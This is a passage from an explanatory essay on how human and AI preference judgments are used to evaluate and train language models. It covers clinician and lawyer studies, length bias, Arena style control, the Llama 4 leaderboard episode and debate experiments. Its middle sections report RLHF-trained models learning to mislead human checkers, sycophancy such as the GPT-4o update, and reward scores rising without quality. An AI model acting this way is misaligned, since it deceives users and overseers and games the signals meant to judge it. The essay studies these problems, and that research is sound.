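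The result casts more doubt on written explanations as a quality check. Developers who ask for justifications hope to catch careless annotators, but Wu found that justifications for swapped responses were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write. The lay judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study may also have chosen for reasons they never mentioned, even though they could quote from both excerpts.

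### Clinicians choosing between medical answers

If lay judges go by ease and polish because they lack knowledge, experts in the subject should do better. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested this with more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries. No patients or other lay people voted. The clinicians compared 13 AI models' answers to medical questions without knowing which model wrote which. They also rated each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness, with negative scores indicating clinically important failures.

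The main result comes from 5,168 comparisons with complete data. Elhassan and colleagues used three groups of features to try to predict which answer a clinician would choose, with a separate logistic regression for each group.

| Features used to predict the choice | Pseudo-$R^2$ | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness ratings | 0.551 | 48.3% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 51.6% |
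| Refusing or referring the patient onward | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| All of the features together | 0.731 | |

The pseudo-$R^2$ measures how much better a model predicts the choices than a coin flip would. If $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the fitted model and $\ell_0$ that of the coin flip, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell}{\ell_0}$$

so 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. To get the shares, the team added up the three separate values and divided each by the total. But the values add up to 1.14, which is more than perfect prediction, so the groups of features must overlap heavily. An accurate answer also tends to be a clear and complete one.

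The last row of the table gives a better idea of what each group contributes. Adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises the value from 0.588 to 0.731, a gain of about 0.14. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises it from 0.551 to 0.731, a gain of 0.18. Either group could supply the remaining 0.41 of predictive power, which is more than half of the total. Surface features add slightly more, but the data can't show whether clinicians were responding to safety or to presentation where the two overlap.

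Also, some of these features may not be superficial. Of the three, only length can be measured without reading the answer. The clinicians rated clarity and completeness themselves, and an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe.

The clinicians rarely chose an answer they had rated as worse, doing so in 4.0% of comparisons for harmlessness and 2.1% for accuracy. When their ratings differed, they chose the safer answer about 93% of the time and the more accurate one about 97% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues emphasize that the chosen answer was no better on harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons and no better on accuracy in 39.0%, but most of those were ties, where the clinicians had to choose on other grounds.

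Those percentages may be too high, because the same person chose between the answers and rated them. Someone who liked an answer overall may have rated it generously on everything, and a mistake the clinician missed would have affected both the choice and the accuracy score. Clinicians also agreed with one another less about accuracy than about most other qualities. Having an independent panel check the answers against medical guidelines would be a much stricter test.

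Elhassan and colleagues also found that the most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a harmlessness failure rate of 18.0%, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second. However, the models answered different mixes of questions, and they warn against using the figures to rank models by how dangerous they are. Winning answers tended to be longer. Long answers failed on accuracy about 50% of the time, compared with 24% for short ones, perhaps because difficult cases call for longer answers.

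Even a perfect judge can't indicate that both answers are bad when asked only which is better. On questions about electrocardiograms, clinicians rated 89.9% of the answers as inaccurate or harmful. A clinician comparing two bad answers could still pick a winner, and a leaderboard would count it like any other win. A developer who needs to know whether an answer is safe enough to give to a patient has to ask that question directly.

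### Lawyers and longer answers

Asking directly also has difficulties, as an experiment in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed. In it, 51 practicing lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged answers to 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as drafting a summary of a credit agreement. On some tasks, the lawyers scored each answer against a detailed checklist, or rubric, that legal experts had written. On others, they picked the better of two answers.

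This kind of work has no answer key, so the team instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good or intermediate answers, varying qualities such as depth, precision and judgment together. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience considered the differences realistic. The team then tested whether the lawyers' evaluations would rank the answers in the intended order.

Comparisons matched the intended quality order much better than rubric scores did. The lawyers picked the answer with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, but their rubric scores ranked the two answers correctly only 54.2% of the time. After the team pooled the judgments on each task, the rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match. Comparisons were also faster, with a median time of 1.92 minutes, compared with 4.73 for rubric scoring.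 This is good evidence for Thurstone's idea that people can judge relative quality when they struggle to put a number on it, though a different rubric might have done better.

However, the better answer was nearly always the longer one, so picking the longer answer every time would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. The lawyers matched it only two-thirds of the time, so they clearly weren't just choosing by length, but length could still have helped them.

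To find out, the team brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed the lengths. For example, if an excellent answer had 1,000 words and the intermediate one had 500, the team kept the excellent answer and had the model write a new intermediate answer of about 1,500 words, which kept the gap the same size. In 300 comparisons, the share of choices for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues estimate the role of length with a simple model. Let $Q$ be the advantage that the excellent answer gets from everything except length, and $L$ the advantage it gets from being longer. Reversing the lengths changes only the sign of $L$:

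$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $L = 0.133$, and then $Q = 0.070$. Length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over a coin flip (0.133 of 0.203). The model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time if both answers were the same length. Only 12 lawyers took part, so the estimate is rough, and the 95% interval for the share associated with length runs from about 44% to 94%.

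That 66% need not be bias. A longer legal answer often covers an exception or a risk that a shorter one omits and that a client would want to know about. The rewritten answers may also have improved, since a model that has to fill 1,500 words may add useful analysis as well as padding, even when told to write at an intermediate level. If so, some of the lawyers who switched to the longer answer were right, and the "excellent" label no longer identified the better answer.

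Lawyers' preference for the intended better answer also barely grew with the difference in length. In the original comparisons, they chose it 64.0% of the time when the difference was smallest and 65.7% of the time when it was largest. If they had simply been rewarding extra words, the second figure should have been much higher. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer, which they could see at a glance, and not to how much longer it was. An experimenter could separate length from substance by adding sentences with no legal content to one answer and leaving everything else unchanged.

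More experience didn't help the lawyers match the intended order. Those with four to seven years in practice matched it in 74% of comparisons, and those with 20 years or more in 56%. The most experienced group had seven members, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also mean that senior lawyers rely less on length, or that their criteria for excellent legal work differ from those a language model applies. The experiment had no lay judges, so it can't show how much a law degree helps.

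### Knowing what went wrong

A judge needs some knowledge of the user's own situation, which an expert may lack too. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected real conversations in which users had complained about a chatbot's answer. One AI model revised each answer twice, once after seeing the complaint and once without it. A strong AI judge then compared the two revisions, seeing the user's original question but not the complaint.

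When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision in 34% of cases if a large model had made the revisions, and in 54% if a small one had. The judge could also declare a tie, so 34% is not necessarily worse than guessing. Another model had decided which revisions fixed the problem, and a human check agreed only weakly with its decisions on these conversations.

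In a second test, the researchers planted the errors themselves. Some errors removed a crucial detail. For instance, a database command that deletes a company's inactive accounts became one that deletes every account. The dangerous command looks almost the same as the original, but is shorter and tidier. On the planted errors, the judge chose the corrected revision 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. The human check agreed closely with the labels in this test, so bad labels are less likely to explain the judge's failures.

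The judge in these tests was a machine, and people might do better or worse. But the user who complained had tried the answer and seen it fail, which neither a crowdworker nor a professor would have done. Using an answer can raise $w_q$ in the weighted score as much as training in the subject can. When failures soon become obvious, this favors collecting judgments from people after they have used the answer. It wouldn't help with a medical answer whose harm takes years to appear.

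### What more judgments can and cannot fix

Many comparisons are inconclusive because too few people made them. Lee examined 34 pairs of models that had each received at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. In six of them, the preferred model's win rate was within ten points of 50%, and a typical pair in that group would need about 500 votes for a reliable result. Close contests were more common on a site for comparing computer code, where they made up 41% of comparisons. The right remedy for close contests is to collect more votes, and failing to find a difference doesn't mean the models are equally good.

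Better questions can also reduce the number of votes needed. Lee compared Arena, where visitors ask whatever they like, with MT-Bench, a fixed set of structured questions. For the same pairs of models, results varied about 1.5 times as much from question to question on Arena as on MT-Bench. Each MT-Bench vote therefore carries more information, although a fixed set covers fewer of the things people ask.

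Votes stop helping when they depend on one another. Suppose $n$ judgments have a correlation of $\rho$, perhaps because the same few annotators made all of them. They are then worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judgments. However large $n$ becomes, this can never exceed $1/\rho$. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,051 independent judgments. With a correlation of just 0.001, the ceiling is 1,000, so no number of annotations would be enough. Lee found almost no correlation of this kind among Arena votes, since visitors rarely ask the same question twice. A company that pays a small team to label thousands of similar pairs should worry about it more.

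More votes also cannot remove a shared error or settle a difference in taste. Lee's formula, applied to the fiction study, implies that about 480 judgments from general readers would reliably show a preference for prompted AI prose over that of trained writers, while about 50 judgments from experts would reliably show the opposite. Both results would be statistically sound, but they would not establish which group's preference should count.

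The lawyers' choices are a similar example. If the excellent answers were better than the longer rewrites, about 660 judgments at the observed rate of 43.7% would reliably favor the worse answer. Collecting another 10,000 would only narrow the margin of error. Matching the answers for length, or correcting for length statistically, would help more.

### Which properties lay judges followed

General readers' choices most clearly followed ease of reading, which is a good guide to quality when the aim is the reader's comfort. Their choices followed the author's style only when the difference was large. With fine-tuned excerpts, general readers (80%) and experts (74%) favored the same side. With prompted excerpts, experts chose the human writer's imitation 71% of the time, while general readers split almost evenly.

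Lay readers tended to prefer the writing whose literary craft trained writers judged worse, until fine-tuning removed the habits that experts disliked. Whether non-experts prefer the more factually accurate answer depends on whether they can check it. The labelers who compared summaries of Reddit posts could reread the post, but the annotator who praised the claim that Lucifer is a planet had no source to consult.

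In the evidence here, only professionals judged medical safety and legal soundness. They did reasonably well but tended to choose longer answers, and nothing in their results suggests that lay people would be less prone to this. Expertise helps most when the judge can use it to decide what to check. A clinician who has time only to skim two long answers may choose much as a patient would.

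## What happens when a model is trained to win comparisons?

The clinicians and lawyers compared answers from models that had not been trained on their choices. When a developer trains a model on people's choices, the model learns to give answers those people prefer. Judgments accurate enough to rank finished answers may therefore be a poor training target.

### Picking the best of 16

The simplest way to optimize for a judge is to have a model write several answers and keep the judge's favorite. Suppose it writes 16, which vary in quality $Q$ and polish $P$. Both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lay judge gives each answer the score

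$$S = 0.5\,Q + 1.0\,P$$

If quality and polish are independent, this judge scores the better of two random answers higher about 65% of the time. The lawyers in JudgmentBench picked the answer intended to be better about as often.

The score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1.0^2}$, or 1.118, and the highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning answer's expected quality and polish are therefore

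$$E[Q] = 1.77 \times \frac{0.5}{1.118} \approx 0.79 \qquad\qquad E[P] = 1.77 \times \frac{1.0}{1.118} \approx 1.58$$

Quality improves, but polish improves twice as much. A judge who responded only to quality would have raised it by 1.77.

The result changes if quality and polish have a correlation of $r$. The expected quality of the winner is then

$$E[Q] = 1.77 \times \frac{0.5 + r}{\sqrt{1.25 + r}}$$

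which is negative when $r$ is below −0.5.

| Correlation between quality and polish | Change in quality | Change in polish | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.34 | +1.67 | +2.34 |
| 0 | +0.79 | +1.58 | +1.97 |
| −0.5 | 0 | +1.53 | +1.53 |
| −0.7 | −0.48 | +1.55 | +1.31 |

The judge's score rises in every row, so a developer who looked only at the score would see progress even when quality fell. Choosing from more answers makes the drop in quality larger. With a correlation of −0.7, picking the best of 64 answers lowers quality by 0.63 instead of 0.48.

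### When polish costs quality

A correlation below −0.5 is unlikely across all kinds of answers, because clear thinking and clear writing tend to go together. It is more plausible among one model's possible answers to a single question. Suppose a user miscalculates the original price of a jacket as $96 and asks whether that is right. The most pleasing answers confirm the mistake. Someone who asks whether a lump is harmless would probably prefer a confident "yes" to the accurate answer, that a doctor needs to examine it. A word limit can create the same conflict if reassurance takes the place of caveats.

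Pleasing the judge and being accurate can also start to conflict partway through training. A model that writes garbled sentences can become clearer and more accurate at the same time. Once it writes well, most of the remaining ways to please the judge may have nothing to do with accuracy or may reduce it. A developer who sees scores and quality rise together at first can't assume they will keep doing so.

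Reinforcement learning repeats the selection many times. Each round shifts the model toward the answers that scored well, and the updated model writes the next batch. The penalty that OpenAI used to keep InstructGPT close to its starting point limits how far the model shifts, but it doesn't make the judge any better at recognizing quality.

### Rising scores without better answers

Wu tested this kind of selection on actual reward models. In a public Anthropic dataset, Wu randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs, then trained reward models on the results. Each model chose its top-rated answer from up to 64 candidates for each of 200 prompts. Wu used a reward model trained on the original labels as the ground truth.

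With half of the labels swapped, the data contained no information about what people preferred, and the answers the reward model chose were no better than randomly picked ones. But the scores it gave its chosen answers kept rising as it chose from more answers. This was bound to happen, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of eight, whatever the scores mean.

Milder damage was hard to notice, since swapping 10% of the labels reduced the reward model's accuracy on pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. The reward models also relied more on length as more labels were swapped. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. These errors were random, whereas an error shared by most annotators would give a reward model a consistent pattern to learn.

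People's votes can still be useful feedback. After the first round of voting in October 2026, Huang and colleagues gave each AI agent the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it. In the second round, eight of the ten chatbots came closer to NVIDIA's reference model in ratings adjusted for style. The median gain across all ten was 28 points, enough to turn an even contest into 54 to 46.

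The chatbots' scores on capability benchmarks barely changed. The median gain was two percent of the distance between the untrained base model and NVIDIA's model, and changes in ratings had almost no relationship to changes in benchmark scores (a correlation of −0.19). Ten chatbots are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and benchmarks leave out much of what makes a chatbot pleasant to use. Every agent received votes, so the experiment also can't show whether feedback had an effect beyond that of three more days of training.

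The most improved chatbot, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's model to 35 points behind. If their answers had the same style, it would now win about 45% of votes between them, up from 23%. Its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Many of the original answers were probably too short to be useful, so some of the added length may have been a real improvement. The chatbot trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash got worse in a way the voters weren't checking for. Its score on StrongREJECT, a test of how much a model helps with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5.

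### Can people still catch the mistakes?

A reward model's errors matter less if people notice the bad answers that result. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF made people worse at judging a model's outputs.

In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team trained one version with a reward model that imitated earlier human judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, a small DeepSeek model received a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. The team chose this reward because pilot participants had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

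Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork then had three minutes to decide which answer to each reading question was correct. They could consult the passages, but these averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Participants saw one output at a time and didn't know whether the model had produced it before or after RLHF. They earned more for correct judgments.

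Participants accepted the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The second measure in the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Participants' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated human judgments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
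| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the model was trained with imitated human judgments, participants did worse than a coin flip on the reading questions. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of participants, depending on the setup, so the change wasn't due to a few gullible people. Participants were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for correct answers, it became more accurate and misled people far less often.

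Participants judged single outputs, so the experiment resembles consultancy more than a side-by-side comparison. They were also experienced readers and programmers, and less skilled people might have done worse.

### A disputed result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute Wen and colleagues' description of their setup as standard. They inspected the code and found that the training program cut each reading passage to 482 tokens, usually too few to answer the question, and gave the reward models none of it. Without the relevant text, the model being trained could do little better than guess and argue persuasively, and the reward models could only score how the argument sounded.

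Chandna and colleagues reran the training that used Arena votes. With the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat, as in the first study. They then switched to a newer model that could read more text, had it reason step by step, and gave the full passage to both that model and the reward model. This time, accuracy rose substantially along with the reward.

They blame the missing text for the original result, but when they cut the passages again in their follow-up and kept the other changes, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, though it was much lower than with the full text. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must therefore have helped too. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the tests with people. For programming, they found that about 30% of the problem descriptions had lost their endings because they were too long, but they consider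 this less likely to explain most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues replied that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long article either. This fairly describes some annotation work, though their paper hadn't explained the decision.

Wen and colleagues showed that training can make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch, but how often this happens under ordinary conditions is disputed. In the weighted score, hiding the passage from the reward model sets $w_q$ close to zero, which leaves little to reward except persuasiveness. The rerun suggests that much of the problem goes away when both the model and its judge can see the evidence. Access to the evidence doesn't help developers whose annotators don't have time to check it.

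Another possible remedy is to collect judgments later. *RLHS* (2025) compares models trained on immediate feedback with models trained on feedback from judges who have seen a simulation of what happens next. In a test where people used the models for shopping advice, satisfaction with the model trained on immediate feedback was marginally higher at first but fell sharply once people learned how their purchases had turned out. This fits the earlier point that a judge who has used an answer knows more about it, but the method depends on how realistic the simulation is.

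### Learning to agree

Agreeing with the user is an easy way to win approval. AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model sacrifices accuracy to flatter people or endorse their opinions. A model can learn sycophancy even if judges don't generally prefer flattery to the truth.

The underlying difficulty, according to Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) in *From Weights to Words*, is that two options usually differ in many ways, and a choice between them doesn't reveal which difference mattered. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, we assume the reason was the small classes and not Brown's earlier place in the alphabet, but a standard preference model starts with no such assumption.

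Suppose users state an opinion in 100 questions and are right in 80. In those 80, judges choose the answer that agrees with the user, which is also the correct one. In the other 20, judges must choose between an answer that agrees and one that is correct, and they pick the one that agrees 12 times. The rule "prefer the answer that agrees with the user" then predicts 92 of the 100 choices, while "prefer the correct answer" predicts 88. A reward model that had to follow one of these rules would learn to prefer agreement, and a chatbot trained on it would endorse all 20 of the users' mistakes, although the judges endorsed only 12.

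In this example, training favors agreement when judges choose it in more than half of the conflicts. A crowdworker judging a stranger's conversation has little personal reason to prefer agreement. Users rating answers to their own questions have more reason, because the chatbot is endorsing or correcting their opinions.

Wu also tested how readily language models give in to pressure. Each model chose between two AI responses, explained its choice, and then faced explicit pressure to change its mind. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%, even though most of them would correct a calm but mistaken statement about which response they had chosen. The test didn't compare models before and after preference training, so the results don't establish that such training caused the behavior.

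### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was flattering people and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions."

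One of several changes in the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI explained that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users' ratings can favor agreeable responses. It believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse.

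OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive, which it later called "the wrong call."

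User ratings therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will tend to flatter them, and it will score higher on a test based on the same ratings. A test can catch this problem only if it measures something the training didn't reward. In this case, the experts' impressions were the closest thing to such a test.

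OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish results for each change separately, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Users also gave those ratings to single answers rather than comparing two. In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over problems with a model's behavior even when user tests look good.

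### How Arena corrects for style

Public leaderboards also give developers a reason to please voters. Arena addresses this with style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the regression it uses to compute ratings.

The regression can separate a model's rating from the effect of length because each model's answers vary in length from question to question. If models generally win more often when their answers are unusually long for them, the regression attributes those extra wins to length. Suppose one model wins 60% of its votes against another, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. Arena's published weight for length in 2024 was about 0.25. Subtracting that leaves a log-odds of 0.16, so the first model would win only 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

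When Li and colleagues first applied the method in 2024, length mattered far more than the formatting features. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models. A version that it had not released to the public, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, did very well on Arena. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." They also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

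Arena then added the public version, which did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a social media post that put it in 32nd place. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation.

The votes were genuine, and visitors apparently preferred the experimental model's answers. The ranking misled people because they couldn't download the model that had earned it. The gap between the two versions suggests that tuning a model's conversational style can move it a long way up a leaderboard, though the tuning may have changed more than style.

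*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that developers could also gain an advantage by testing many models privately and publishing only the best result. In one month before the release of Llama 4, Meta privately tested as many as 27 models on Arena, which didn't require developers to publish all their results. Publishing only the best result favors lucky models as well as good ones. If 27 equally good versions had ratings with a random error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

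The paper also found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The researchers see a risk of overfitting to the leaderboard, though the model may also have become better at answering the questions people actually ask. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize.

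*Sentiment Control* added emojis and tone to the features covered by Arena's style control. An AI model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones. Once the rankings also controlled for emojis and tone, the experimental Llama 4 model and Grok-3 dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose.

### Can style be subtracted?

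A developer who knows that voters like length and bold type could subtract the effect of both from the score. In the example with 16 answers, subtracting exactly 1.0 times the polish would leave only quality in the score, and picking the winner would raise quality by the full 1.77.

In practice, developers don't measure every kind of polish. Suppose polish has two independent parts that matter equally, formatting and a confident tone, and the developer can measure only formatting. Subtracting the effect of formatting from the score increases the gain in quality from 0.79 to 1.02, a worthwhile improvement. But the gain in confidence also increases, from 1.12 to 1.44, because tone now accounts for more of what remains in the score. Partial correction can therefore make a model sound more confident than no correction would.

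Subtraction can also remove real quality. Suppose length is the only kind of polish and has a correlation of 0.7 with quality. A regression without a measure of quality gives length a weight of 1.35 instead of 1.0, because the estimate also includes the effect of the quality that comes with length ($0.5 \times 0.7$). Picking the best of 16 answers by the corrected score raises quality by 1.26, compared with 1.52 for the uncorrected score. With a correlation of 0.5, correction still helps, raising quality by 1.53 instead of 1.34. The two scores do equally well at a correlation of about 0.6.

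A developer can't tell from votes alone which side of that point they are on. An experiment that randomly pads some answers could help, since padding makes an answer longer without making it better. Li and colleagues said in 2024 that they hoped to run randomized trials of this kind. Deciding what counts as style is also hard. In Arena's tone data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "roast me," where an insult is part of a good answer.

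The best evidence on whether correction makes a ranking more accurate comes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes on 116 models and adjusted the ranking for 13 features, including formatting, length, readability and variety of vocabulary. The adjustment moved 36 models by at least ten places, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places.

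But the adjusted rankings didn't clearly match outside benchmarks better than the original ones. The adjustment may have removed about as much information about quality as bias, or the benchmarks may measure different abilities from the ones French users cared about. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, so that readers can see how much a model's rank depends on presentation.

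They also found that the features overlap too much to separate cleanly. A one-standard-deviation advantage in headers went with 22% higher odds of winning when considered by itself, but 9% after they accounted for the other kinds of formatting. A varied vocabulary, one of the two most stable features, went with 17% higher odds. Few editors would call that a surface feature, and subtracting its effect could penalize good writing.

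Asking people what mattered to them may work better than inferring it from their votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed participants what a model had inferred from each of their choices and let them correct it. The corrections helped the model predict their later choices. This is somewhat surprising because Wu found that people will justify choices they never made, but stated reasons can be informative even when they are imperfect. The experiments covered moral dilemmas and films, where people know their own tastes, but annotators who can't tell that an answer is wrong can't report that they overlooked the error.

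### Arena's current rules

Arena has changed its rules since the Llama 4 episode. Under the policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model that developers test before release must be identical to the one they release, or Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. Arena marks scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw the ones they don't want, so they can choose the version voters like best. Its published score, however, now has to hold up with new voters.

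The list of corrections has also grown. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons in March 2026. It found that voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage when their developer had also made the model used earlier in the chat. Arena now adjusts for both effects. In August 2025, it stopped using style control by default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there.

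In June 2026, Arena introduced a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code. The leaderboard relies less on votes and uses signs of success or failure in people's sessions, such as whether they download the files an agent makes or have to ask again. In October, Arena added an index of failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task.

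An agent can't raise these scores by using bold type, but a poorly chosen measure can still reward the wrong behavior. Until September 2026, Arena's "steerability" score recorded only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. Agents that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and those that got things right the first time earned no credit. Arena now counts every conversation turn it can evaluate.

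## Does hearing both sides make the judge more accurate?

Correcting for style can keep bold type from raising an answer's rank on a leaderboard, but it doesn't help a voter who can't tell which of two answers is true. Debate is meant to help that voter by giving each advocate a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers have tested debate with human judges several times, and the results at first seem contradictory.

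### How the experiments work

An experiment on debate needs a question with a known answer, a judge who can't answer it alone, and advocates who can. Several teams have used reading comprehension questions. The advocates read a science fiction story of about 5,000 words. The judge sees a question and two possible answers, one right and one tempting but wrong. The stories are old and fictional, so judges rarely start with an opinion.

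The judge's accuracy after a debate needs a baseline, such as accuracy with no help or accuracy under consultancy, where a lone consultant defends one answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned the consultant one of the two answers at random, so a judge who believes every consultant is right half the time, no better than guessing. They designed this as a worst case of RLHF, in which an AI has learned to sound truthful whether or not it is.

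### Early failures and a first success

The first attempts found no benefit. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about a story, in up to 500 characters and with a few short quotations from it. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to choose an answer, and could search the story in that time. They were least accurate with only the story and most accurate with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments gave no clear improvement.

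Those arguments didn't respond to each other, so one could fairly object that this wasn't a real debate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added a round of rebuttals, gave judges up to five minutes, and kept only the 16 who had done best in a pilot. With ordinary incentives, these judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time after reading arguments and rebuttals, which was not a statistically significant difference.

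Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judge, except for passages the debaters quoted. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as advocates and judges. Each debater could write 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04). On average, judges saw 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies.

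Judges also stated how likely each answer was, and their score was

$$\log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability they gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. A judge who is 90% sure scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, so confident mistakes are expensive. The average was −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies. People who questioned a human consultant would have scored better by never listening, although they picked the right answer three times out of four.

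The team added consultancy several months after debates had begun, and the mix of participants changed over that time, so some of the 10-point gap could come from who was judging and when. When GPT-4 was the advocate, the gap vanished, and judges were 78% accurate in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

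A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that AI advocates clearly made judges more accurate. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and then chose the most persuasive. The 21 human judges had passed a training phase and a test of how well they agreed and explained themselves. They were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with no help. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to accuracy.

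| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Without advocates | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to five minutes | 74.8% | | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | Quotations only | | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Quotations only | | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

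### What a verified quotation adds

In both successful experiments, software marked the passages an advocate had copied word for word from the story, so judges knew they were genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without these marks, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different plot, and the judge would have no way to find out.

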